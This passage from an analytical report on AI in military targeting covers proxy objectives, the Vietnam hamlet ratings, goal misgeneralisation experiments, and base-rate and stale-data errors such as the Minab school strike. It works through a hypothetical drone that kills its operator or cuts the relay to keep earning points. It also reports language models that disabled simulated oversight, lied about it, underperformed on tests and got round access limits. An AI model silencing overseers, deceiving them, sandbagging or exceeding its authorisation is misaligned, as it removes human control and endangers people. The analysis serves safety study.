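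Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in the proxy is a real gain. No-strike lists do a little of this, but an attacker cannot bomb an enemy without changing its perceptions. In the second, a person updates the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees an improvement only if the proxy covers whatever matters most at the time and the robot sacrifices omitted attributes only where that raises the proxy. Without that last condition, the safest policy in the worst case is to switch the robot off immediately.

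The robot also must not change the world much between updates. At the pace of the Iran war's first 38 days, a staff that reviewed target values weekly would strike about 2,400 targets between reviews.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives conditions under which a fixed objective that rewards outcomes leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe. Simple or random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount produces valuable results. A program that can only match listed weapons to listed targets could pursue few of the extreme strategies that concern the paper. The result would matter more for a planner that could choose its own means.

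### Hamlet ratings in the Vietnam War

The Vietnam War provides a historical test because the United States scored settlements by computer and used the scores to help decide where to bomb. Under the Hamlet Evaluation System, which began in January 1967, US district advisers graded the hamlets in their districts each month on military, political, economic and social conditions. Among hamlets not controlled by the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, grades ran from A (most secure) to E (least secure).

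The Army soon commissioned a check of the advisers' ratings, published as *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968). Separate teams interviewed advisers in 40 districts and, in 28 of these, 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials. The researchers then compared the advisers' ratings with ratings based on the interviews. On security, the advisers' ratings correlated at 0.53 with those based on hamlet chiefs' answers, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. On development, such as schools and public works, the correlation was 0.30. The advisers' overall ratings correlated at only 0.07 with those based on villagers' answers.

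Pool and colleagues judged the system basically sound for tracking national and district trends, but doubted some of the indicators for individual hamlets. The figure of 0.07 is hard to interpret because the villagers could comment on only 16 of the 35 topics and the interviewers could not safely visit the least secure hamlets. The study also tested only whether observers agreed, since nobody had an independent measure of a hamlet's security. One of its recommendations was that advisers could use the ratings to identify priority areas for military operations.

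A revised system replaced the advisers' personal grades with a calculation. In *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, Dell and Querubin (2017) reconstructed this calculation from old computer tapes and uncatalogued documents. Advisers and their staff answered 169 questions about each hamlet, some monthly and some quarterly. The program grouped most of the questions into 19 topics. For each topic, it started by treating all five grades as equally likely, then used Bayes's rule to update the probabilities with each answer.

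Suppose a topic had only one question, and the answer was that the hamlet had suffered no attacks. If that answer has a probability of 0.9 in an A hamlet, 0.7 in a B, 0.5 in a C, 0.3 in a D and 0.1 in an E, the updated probabilities of the grades are 0.36, 0.28, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04. With grades scored from 5 points for an A down to 1 for an E, the expected score is 3.8, which rounds to 4, a B. The program then combined the 19 rounded scores, two or three at a time, into one grade for the hamlet.

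The real probabilities came from military officers, who received a survey inviting them to help design "a Bayesian processor". Their answers varied widely. The designers discarded the extreme ones and averaged the rest.

Air planners considered the final grade, regional goals and the positions of friendly and enemy forces when allocating weekly bombing missions. More than half of the air attacks in South Vietnam did not respond to current intelligence. Until 1968, planners had to work through a long questionnaire for each sortie. The military then shortened the procedure so that planners could allocate many more sorties.

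Because scores were rounded, a hamlet that scored 4.49 on some topic could end up with a lower grade than an almost identical hamlet that scored 4.51. Dell and Querubin found that hamlets just below such thresholds were significantly more likely to be bombed, so they could compare similar hamlets that differed mainly in how much bombing they received. Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points (the sample average was 38%). It lowered by 25 points the chance that the local government collected taxes. These effects did not appear during a 1969 pilot, when the computer calculated the grades but nobody sent them to planners.

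Bombing also made a hamlet less secure, which lowered its grade in the next quarter and made further bombing more likely.

Supporters of bombing had expected villagers to see it differently. Walt Rostow, President Johnson's national security adviser, wanted to convince peasants that the central government was "the wave of the future". The ratings measured how secure a hamlet was and did not test this theory. Planners treated low security as a reason to bomb, but they had no measure of what the bombing would achieve. More accurate ratings would not have solved this, because an insecure hamlet would still have received a low grade.

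The estimates apply to hamlets that planners bombed because of a low grade, usually when they had limited intelligence. Planners would have struck a known headquarters regardless of its grade, so the study provides little evidence about such targets. According to Dell and Querubin, *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) also found that bombing increased insurgent activity, but it used a weaker method, which predicted where bombs fell from earlier insurgent activity. By contrast, Lyall's study of Chechnya found fewer insurgent attacks from villages that Russian forces had shelled. The evidence from Vietnam is strong for that war, but it doesn't show that bombing always backfires.

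The ratings have been more useful to later researchers as a record than they were to planners as a guide. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) used them to study what drives violence against civilians. Dell and Querubin consider the data noisy but reasonable, and note that large changes in the grade followed real changes in security. They cite the historian Gregory Daddis, who blamed overreliance on summary statistics more than careless data collection.

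Soldiers and analysts still disagree about whether to repeat the exercise. Bithorn (2014), in *The Haunting Rhymes of America's Wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan*, wanted a similar system in Afghanistan because commanders there were focusing too much on enemy activity. But Ben Connable of RAND, a research organisation, argues in a monograph reviewed in Strategic Studies Quarterly that central, aggregated metrics don't suit a kind of war that differs from place to place.

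### Prediction and judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a vehicle under a tarpaulin is a launcher. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth. In the two-target example, the 0.7 chance of destroying a target is a prediction, and the fuel store's score of 6 is mostly a judgment. Machine learning has made prediction much easier, and they argue that this makes judgment more valuable because a decision needs both.

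How much a task can be automated depends on the data and the difficulty of the judgment. Software does well at logistics, which has plentiful data and clear goals. When the goals are clear but the data is poor, software risks attacking the wrong target. Intelligence and planning often have plenty of data but require difficult judgments, so people and machines need to work together. Strategy and command usually lack both good data and clear goals, and Goldfarb and Lindsay think people have the advantage in those tasks.

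When people can specify a judgment in advance, software can apply it to thousands of cases. A commander could decide once that any launcher firing at ships is worth 10. Political conditions make judgments harder to specify in advance because there are so many of them. In *Prediction Judgment and Complexity*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model judgment as the effort of working out an action's value in each possible situation. For the government building, people would have to work out its value without talks, during secret talks, during public talks, after a split in the enemy's cabinet, and so on.

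The enemy can also create situations that nobody anticipated. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect that when software solves one problem well, the enemy will change the problem, for example by presenting targets that are more controversial to attack. If an attacker spares any building used for negotiations, the enemy might move its missile headquarters into one.

The boundary between prediction and judgment is less clear in practice. The penalty of 12 combined a prediction, the chance that the enemy would abandon the talks, with a judgment about what a ceasefire was worth. Software might improve the prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay also wrote before language models could produce fluent arguments about political priorities. Such a model can generate a value for a ceasefire and might predict quite well what a particular minister would say. But predicting the minister's answer doesn't settle whether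 the government should adopt it, or resolve a disagreement between ministers.

### Estimating success and escalation

Some of the same difficulties arise when leaders are deciding whether to use force at all. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, examines two requirements from the just war tradition, the body of moral thought about when and how to fight. The first is that a war should have a reasonable prospect of success, and the second is that a limited strike should be unlikely to escalate into open war. Both seem to call for a probability, which makes software attractive.

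Renic accepts that people estimate these probabilities badly. Leaders have started wars out of revenge, fear and frustration, and have repeatedly overestimated their chances of winning. In February 2022, Russian and Western experts widely expected Russia to overwhelm Ukraine quickly. Software could search more data and would not panic or hold a grudge.

Renic objects that past wars provide no common measure of success. Ukraine could define it as recovering Crimea, recovering everything Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. The definition differs between wars and can change during one, so a model trained on past victories may be learning from cases that aren't comparable. Morale and luck also affect the result but are hard to record. In Libya in 2011, a model would probably have predicted NATO's military victory correctly, but the prediction would have left out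 the country's political disintegration afterwards.

Renic considers the software's effect on its users a more serious danger. They could come to treat what a just peace is, and what should be sacrificed for it, as technical questions, and lose the moral and political wisdom needed to answer them. A system that constantly proposes actions could also strengthen action bias, the tendency to prefer doing something over doing nothing. Renic compares this to goalkeepers who dive for a penalty when they might do better to stand still, and offers Lavender's 20-second approvals as an imperfect parallel. The proposed remedies include leaving officials enough time to weigh political and moral questions, and testing to find where they lose the ability to intervene.

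The argument about definitions is stronger than the one about users, which relies on analogies rather than experiments on leaders deciding whether to fight. But the argument about definitions is limited too, because some political questions are specific enough to answer. "Will Ukraine succeed?" has no single answer, but "will the enemy leave the talks within a week if this building is destroyed?" does, and software could help with it. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasts while remaining unreliable for judgment. A better forecast of that kind would make the cost of 12 more accurate only if somebody had asked the question.

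### The case for scoring

The best defence of target values is that planners without them also rely on crude measures, often worse ones. In Vietnam the US Army judged its progress partly by the number of enemy dead, while the air force favoured sorties flown and tons of bombs dropped. In 1970 the Army's general counsel found "a certain inescapable logic" in the charge that emphasising body counts led troops to break the rules of engagement. The Marines, in the next region, preferred to measure security work and aid. The officers who supplied probabilities for the hamlet ratings also disagreed widely, but their disagreement would have gone unseen if they had simply used their own judgment.

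An explicit number can be checked. An officer who sees a 10 next to the government building can ask whether it takes the talks into account, which is harder to do with a colleague's instinct that the building matters. Dell and Querubin could show that bombing had backfired because the answers, probability tables and rounded scores still existed, and they recomputed every score more than four decades later. The answers and scores survived partly by luck, on computer tapes that would probably not exist without a subpoena that resulted from a lawsuit involving IBM. The study is good evidence that scoring permits correction, though it came too late to help anyone in Vietnam.

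A staff could deal with much of the timing problem by storing two values for the building, one for talks and one for no talks, or by making each value expire unless an officer renews it. A cap on strikes against fuel stores would deal with combinations of strikes, if the staff knew the limit. Because the enemy's reaction is uncertain, the staff would need a range of values, and they could send the plan to a senior official whenever a plausible value would change it. Scoring can't settle what a war is for, but it can reveal that two ministers disagree, for example when one writes down −2 and the other 10 for the same target.

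All of this requires software that uses explicit values and someone with the time and political knowledge to review them. If a language model assigns weapons directly, an officer who knows about the talks may have no value of 10 to change.

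## Objectives that depart from what was authorised

People can infer the objective of a system trained by reinforcement learning only from its behaviour. The system may pursue an objective its commander never authorised, even when every sensor and motor works. Divergence means that a system competently pursues an objective that differs from what someone authorised or intended.

### Divergence, error, malfunction and disobedience

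The drone in the shipping case crossed the ridge and destroyed a launcher outside its authorised area and time. This was an error if its map put the ridge a kilometre too far east, so that it wrongly placed the launcher inside the valley. It was a malfunction if the steering jammed and the drone drifted across. It was disobedience if the crew had orders to stay in the valley and flew the drone over the ridge anyway. It was divergence if the map and clock were right, the controls worked and nobody ordered the crossing, but the drone crossed because destroying a launcher beyond the ridge earned the same point as destroying one inside the valley.

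The other country would see the same wreckage in both cases, but the repairs differ. A better map fixes a map error but not an objective that departs from what was authorised. If the objective is the problem, a faster drone with sharper sensors would only reach more launchers that it has no permission to attack. An engineer can often tell the two problems apart by correcting the map and flying the mission again. If the drone now turns back at the ridge, the problem was a map error.

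Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, distinguished divergence from malfunction in a simulated world. By following an expert bot, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a malfunction. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided the obstacles and followed the new bot, losing more and more points even though its inputs included its past rewards. It scored worse than an agent acting at random, which would usually have earned 0 or 1.

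Under their definition, a system has a goal if its behaviour looks like performing that task well, whether or not the machine desires anything. They also require that the system could have performed the intended task, because otherwise the problem is a lack of skill.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reserves "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, and treats harm that it causes without realising as a mistake. "Knowingly" is defined broadly enough to include an instinctive bias picked up in training. Shah and colleagues separate the two because they expect ordinary testing to work well against mistakes, where the tester faces no adversary. Divergence, by contrast, requires no knowledge, so it covers both the drone and the agent that followed the wrong guide.

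### Rewarding the wrong thing

One cause of divergence is reward misspecification, in which designers reward the wrong thing and the system learns what they rewarded. A score of one point per launcher is an example, because it leaves out the valley, the deadline and the purpose.

Designers can also choose a bad measurement. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon that is meant to reduce the enemy's presence by minimising the sound of gunfire, and starts attacking construction sites and firework displays. A designer might well choose noise because microphones can record it and less gunfire on a battlefield usually means fewer enemies shooting.

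Sometimes the reward is defined correctly, but the program that awards it is easy to fool. Suppose a simulator gives the drone a point whenever a launcher disappears from the camera's view. The drone can earn the point by destroying the launcher or by laying smoke in front of it, and training makes it more likely to repeat whichever is easier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio on the same process in AI agents: "When the scoring program does not see the cheating, it pays out anyway".

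Engineers can at least look for this kind of mistake by reading the reward, running the simulator and seeing which behaviour scores well. If the reward is correct, they will find no mistake in it.

### Rewarding the right thing and training another

Goal misgeneralisation happens when designers reward the right thing but the system learns to pursue something else that earned the same reward in training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The best known uses a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and gets 10 points for reaching a coin, which is its only reward. The levels varied widely, but in training the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall.

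The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent crossed the new levels competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end. In training, the agent would have earned the same score on every level whether it was trying to get the coin or to go right, and going right seems to be easier to learn.

A randomly placed coin often lies in the agent's path, so collecting it is weak evidence that the agent is seeking it. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the coin on 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent that ignored the coin got it on 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. It kept moving to the right, past the coin, instead of seeking it out.

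More variety in training helped a lot. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. More variety than that was needed in a maze game where a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese, which at first was always in the top right corner. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around the corner, but the agent kept using the corner as its guide until the region was quite large.

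In a third game, the agent earned points only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it always made sense to pick up every key. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still routinely gathered all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the surplus keys earned it nothing. A targeting planner could acquire a similar habit. If every training scenario required it to destroy the air-defence radars first, it might go on destroying radars in a campaign where they were no longer in the way.

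Langosco and colleagues name two preconditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce general skill, and some proxy must match the reward in training but diverge from it later. They think almost every real task meets both, but meeting both doesn't guarantee the failure. They deliberately built the matching proxies into their games, so their results can't show how often the failure happens by accident. The agent that followed the wrong guide is better evidence about accidental cases, because Shah, Varma and colleagues came across the failure in a system that nobody had designed to produce it.

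### Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment

The best-known story about a weapon departing from its authorised objective is invented. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a drone that hunted surface-to-air missile sites and earned points for destroying them. In the story, a human operator could refuse permission to strike, and the drone killed the operator because refusals kept it from earning points. Its trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the tower that relayed the operator's messages.

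The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, reported this as a simulated test. According to The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator*, Hamilton then told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the events took place as first described, and could not establish the source of the thought experiment.

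The story is therefore no evidence about how drones behave, but it does pose a real problem about incentives. Hamilton gave no numbers, so suppose the drone gets 10 points per target and the operator refuses 30% of the time. With the operator in place, a target earns 0.7 × 10 = 7 points on average. Without the operator it earns 10, so the veto costs the drone 3 points per target. In general, the gain per target from silencing the operator is

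$$G = q\,(r - c)$$

where $q$ is the chance of a refusal, $r$ is the reward for destroying a target and $c$ is the reward for obeying a refusal. In Hamilton's story $c$ is zero. The table gives the drone's average total over a mission with 20 targets, assuming that it may fire if it hears nothing and that cutting off the operator takes no time.

| Scoring rule | Leaves the operator alone | Kills the operator | Destroys the tower | Flies out of radio range |
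|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per target destroyed | 140 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| The same, minus 100 for killing the operator | 140 | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| The same, minus 100 for either attack | 140 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 10 points per target destroyed or refusal obeyed | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

Each penalty deters only one bad act. The drone still loses 60 points to refusals, so it can gain up to 60 points by avoiding them in any way the designers haven't penalised. After penalising attacks on the operator and the tower, the designers would have to think of flying out of range, hiding behind a hill, and so on. The penalty for killing the operator also has to increase with the length of the mission. With 34 targets, the drone loses 102 points to refusals, and killing the operator would again raise its score.

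The last rule removes the incentive to silence the operator. If an obeyed refusal earns as much as a destroyed target, $r - c$ is zero and the drone gains nothing by silencing the operator, however often the operator refuses. But the drone also gains nothing by protecting the radio link, so a small gain from something else, such as the minute it saves by not waiting for an answer, would be enough to make it silence the operator. If the drone also chooses which targets to submit, it could propose a hospital, obey the refusal and collect 10 points.

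The War Zone raised a more basic objection to the story, asking how the drone could fire without a human's go-ahead if it needed one for every strike. A drone that can fire only on the operator's signal can't earn points once the operator is dead, so its score depends on the operator staying alive and willing to approve strikes. The War Zone also asked why anyone would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could make such attacks impossible, for example with geofencing, which sets hard limits on where a drone can operate. In addition, trial and error can teach a drone to attack its operator only if the simulator includes an operator.

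### When authorisation is withdrawn

Unlike a refusal, which applies to one target, a ceasefire cancels permission for all targets at once, often in the middle of a mission. In the shipping case, the commander withdrew permission at two o'clock, but the drone's objective stayed the same.

Designers could again try to reward obedience, but the reward would now have to match the points the drone would have earned in the rest of the mission. If each launcher earns 10 points and the drone is expected to destroy six more by six o'clock, obeying a recall at two has to be worth 60 points. At five, with perhaps one launcher left, it has to be worth only 10. A flat reward of 30 would be too small at two and too large at five, when the drone would score more by provoking a recall, for instance by circling a school until someone recalled it.

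Even a correct reward might not produce a system that stops. In another experiment by Shah, Varma and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points but protected it from monsters. The researchers trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around and shields were worth having, then ran it for 200 steps. Agents often destroyed all the monsters early in the longer run, but the one trained on 25 steps kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include some time without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

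A weapon would be in the same position if all its training exercises ended while the war continued. The obvious remedy is to extend the exercises into ceasefires, but ceasefires vary. One may cover a single stretch of front, another may allow return fire, and some collapse within hours. A little variety in training was enough for the coin game, but the maze needed much more, and a designer can't easily tell in advance which of them a weapon will resemble.

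Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, would field a weapon only if it stays within such limits. Their example is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target, which must comply with no-strike zones and ceasefires and must not "creatively" seek targets outside its authorisation. They suggest passing a system if extensive testing finds no violation of set constraints, but concede that complete assurance is arguably impossible.

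Engineers can also leave the objective unchanged but prevent the learned software from firing the weapon on its own. A separate lock could allow firing only while a permission is current, and each permission could lapse after ten minutes unless headquarters renewed it. The drone might still follow a launcher at five past two, but it could not fire once its last permission had lapsed. The War Zone mentions similar devices, such as a remote switch that shuts off the weapons, propulsion or sensors.

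The lock lets an enemy disarm the drone by jamming its radio. A force that bought the drone to fight through jamming would be tempted to extend the ten minutes to ten hours, and news of a ceasefire in the second hour might then never reach it. The drone could then destroy the launcher because of a communication failure, even if its objective had not diverged from what was authorised.

### The evidence for Colijn and Podar's scenarios

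Colijn and Podar use six short, invented scenarios to argue that nobody can reliably control autonomous weapons. The evidence behind the scenarios varies widely.

The mechanism in the gunfire scenario is well supported. So is the mechanism in a scenario where a drone attacks its target in a crowded market without considering the civilians, because its objective leaves them out. Flawed rewards are commonly studied, and the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI models had become better at exploiting loopholes in developers' tests. The idea that an armed force would field a weapon with such a crude flaw is conjecture. A weapon that used explosives to reduce noise would itself be very loud, and a few simulated runs would probably expose the problem.

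Colijn and Podar's example of goal misgeneralisation is a surveillance drone that tracks humanitarian convoys instead of enemy units. The experiments with coins and spheres support the mechanism. But they write that the drone interprets the convoys as "suspicious", which could just be an error about what the convoys are. To find out, somebody would have to give the drone the correct information about the convoys and see whether it kept following them.

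In another scenario, a weapon that keeps learning in the field finds that infrastructure matters to the enemy and begins to destroy bridges and power plants. Shah, Varma and colleagues demonstrated the danger on a very small scale with an agent that earned points for chopping down trees and kept learning as it worked. While it was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became skilled, it usually felled the entire forest, then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. Whether a weapon would go wrong in a similar way is conjecture. Commanders have also bombed power plants on purpose, so such attacks are a divergence only if nobody authorised them.

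The remaining two scenarios involve a system that avoids being stopped. In one, a surveillance system performs well in tests but reports false positives once deployed, so that nobody shuts it down for underperforming. In the other, commanders try to recall a unit as a crisis eases, but the system continues because the recall conflicts with its objective to "defend at all costs". Colijn and Podar cite theoretical papers for both.

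Some laboratory evidence now exists, although it comes from language models and not from weapons. Bengio and colleagues describe models that disabled simulated oversight after researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs". When confronted, the models made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when told that high scores would lead to restrictions. Researchers set up these situations to provoke the behaviour. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities to escape human control altogether.

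This gives the recall scenario some support, at least for a language-model planner given an instruction as careless as "defend at all costs". The surveillance scenario has weaker support because it requires the system to connect its false alarms with its own survival. A reward for each detection would produce the same false alarms without that reasoning.

### Classifiers and planners

Most fielded systems could do few of these things, because they are classifiers. A classifier makes no plans and doesn't learn in use, so it can't come to treat the operator as an obstacle. Browne and Bailey expect near-future military AI to consist of narrow tools too, such as target recognition, route-finding and maintenance forecasting, all under human supervision. A critic could fairly conclude that divergence is a problem for weapons that armed forces mostly don't have, and that focusing on it distracts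 from misidentification, an error classifiers can already make.

The critic is largely right about classifiers. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that goal failures are hard to separate from capability failures in systems trained on labelled examples. If a classifier has learned to recognise roads instead of trucks, the result is a wrong label, and it makes little practical difference whether anyone calls that an error or a divergence. The point also counts against Colijn and Podar, who argue that autonomous weapons depend on classification and that regulators should concentrate on the classifying algorithm. A classifier only assigns labels, so it could not be the part of a weapon that ignores a recall order.

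Freezing a system before use is less reassuring, because the system keeps whatever it learned in training, including behaviour that nobody intended. The coin agent learned to run to the right during training and still did so in testing, when it was no longer learning.

Planning makes more difference, and researchers are working on military planners. In the RAND study *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024) examined reinforcement learning for operational-level command and control, in which a long process leads to a few consequential decisions by a commander. They found that training becomes harder to define precisely as the task becomes broader, which is the problem of reward misspecification, and that no published method solved all the difficulties of a broad application together. They recommended starting with small problems. They also expected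 people to distrust a planner whose process was too large to evaluate, which might keep such planners out of service for some time. Language models that assign weapons, such as the German system for interceptors, are another route to automated planning.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* and OpenAI disclosures reported by Forlini described agents that exceeded their instructions, in some cases by working around access restrictions on real websites. These agents worked with software and web pages, not weapons, but they could plan. The companies had also not set out to produce the failure, whereas Langosco and colleagues did so by placing every coin at the right-hand end.

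## Targeting errors when the objective is right

Suppose the commander in the shipping case corrects the drone's score so that it earns points only for launchers inside the valley, before six o'clock and while permission lasts. Training works, and the drone pursues exactly what the commander authorised. It can still mistake a bus for a launcher and destroy it, which is an error rather than a divergence. Errors arise when information is out of date, conditions differ from those in training, or an enemy hides or fakes targets. They also arise because real targets are rare and many harmless things look like them.

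### Rare targets among lookalikes

Suppose drones film 10,000 vehicles along the enemy's coast, of which 200 (2%) are missile launchers. A classifier flags 180 of the launchers (90%) and 490 of the other 9,800 vehicles (5%), such as fuel tankers and timber lorries. Only 180 of the 670 flagged vehicles, or about 27%, are launchers.

Bayes's rule gives the same answer. If $b$ is the share of candidates that are real targets, $d$ the share of real targets that the classifier flags and $f$ the share of everything else that it flags, then the share of flags that are correct is

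$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05} \approx 0.27$$

The classifier's 90% catch rate is the share of launchers that it flags. An officer who hears the figure might mistake it for the share of flags that are correct.

| Change to the example | Launchers flagged | Other objects flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 180 | 490 | 27% |
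| Classifier catches every launcher | 200 | 490 | 29% |
| False alarms fall from 5% to 1% | 180 | 98 | 65% |
| Camouflage halves detection | 90 | 490 | 16% |
| Enemy adds 200 convincing decoys | 180 | 670 | 21% |
| Only 50 launchers are left | 45 | 490 | 8% |

Catching more launchers barely helps, because the wrong flags come from the 9,800 other vehicles. Reducing false alarms helps much more. In the last row, the attacker has already destroyed 150 launchers, and 92% of new flags are wrong, even though the classifier works as well as it did on the first day. A staff faces this problem when it has used up most of its target list and asks the software for more.

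A single accuracy figure can hide all this. The classifier in the first row labels 94.9% of the vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 98% of them.

The usual remedy is to check each flag with a different sensor. If a radar had the same 90% and 5% rates and its errors were independent of the first sensor's, it would confirm 162 launchers and about 25 other vehicles, so 87% of the confirmed flags would be correct. The gain shrinks if the same things cause errors in both sensors, or if a human reviewer sees only the machine's data.

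### Unfamiliar conditions and deception

The rates of 90% and 5% would also change with the weather, the terrain and the enemy's behaviour. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), Katrina Manson's book on the project reports that the first models' detection accuracy was below 30% in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10%.

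Reporters were still using the 2024 figures after the war with Iran began, but those figures are weak evidence about the models Maven runs now. They also don't separate missed targets from false alarms, so they don't show how many of Maven's flags were wrong. A fair comparison with the analysts would require their score in the same bad weather and the time they took.

An enemy can deliberately make conditions unfamiliar to the classifier. In an Air Force Times interview about Ukraine's drones, Matviyuk said that automatic targeting captured "less than half of the targets" because the rest were camouflaged. Camouflage protects the launchers it hides and also makes the remaining flags less reliable, because the classifier still wrongly flags lorries at the same rate. Decoys reduce reliability more directly by adding false flags.

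### Stale data

A classifier that works perfectly on today's picture doesn't help if the strike relies on a picture from years ago. Suppose a command keeps folders on 1,000 enemy sites, all correct when analysts made them, and 1% of the sites change use each year. If nobody updates the folders, about 68 will be wrong after seven years and 182 after twenty. Not all of those sites will have changed from military to civilian use, but the folders won't show which ones have.

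Periods of this length are realistic. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that some US target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The main US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and Congress's audit office warned in 2020 of long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB, so an analyst can correct an entry in one of them without changing the entry that planners use.

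### Error rates and the number of strikes

If 1% of strikes hit the wrong target, an attacker makes 10 wrong strikes in 1,000, and would have made 130 across the 13,000 targets the White House counted in the first 38 days of the Iran war. The 1% is only an illustration, as the Pentagon has published no error rate for the war. The one reported check of Lavender, in Gaza, put its error rate at 10%.

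Faster targeting can increase the number of mistakes even if it lowers the error rate. A staff that strikes 100 targets with a 3% error rate makes three wrong strikes. If software lets it strike 1,000 targets with a 1% error rate, it makes ten. To keep the number at three, the rate would have to fall to 0.3%. In a particular war, the additional strikes might shorten the fighting and save more civilians than the seven extra mistakes harm, but that is a claim about strategy, and improving the classifier wouldn't prove it.

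Errors also come in clusters. Ten in 1,000 is an average, and a single flaw in a shared database can cause errors in dozens of target folders at once.

### The strike on the school at Minab

Out-of-date information led to the worst known error of the Iran war. On 28 February a Tomahawk cruise missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran (Livingstone 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*). According to later accounts, two missiles struck the school and its grounds. The intended target appears to have been a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, less than 100 yards from the school.

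The building had once been part of the base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that a wall separating the two was built between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and notes an outdoor play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of a Bloomberg investigation published in September 2026, describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings.

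US databases continued to list the compound as a military site. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times but never corrected its entry. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, an essay by a blogger, suggests that planners had probably put the building into a contingency plan for war with Iran before it became a school, and that the plan was then stored unused. This is a guess, but it fits how regional commands prepare folders in peacetime.

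Commanders had a general warning even without the analyst's note. CNN's Cohen reported in July, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that critical databases carried warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes, including the one that hit the school. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

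US procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear from public reports whether anyone requested vetting for Minab.

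According to Erfan's summary of Bloomberg, the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had meanwhile cut its civilian-protection staff by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-protection official looked at the Minab site before the strike. A search of open sources would have found the school, which Reuters discovered in Iranian business listings. A larger team might still have missed it, since officials with the same database would have seen the same entry.

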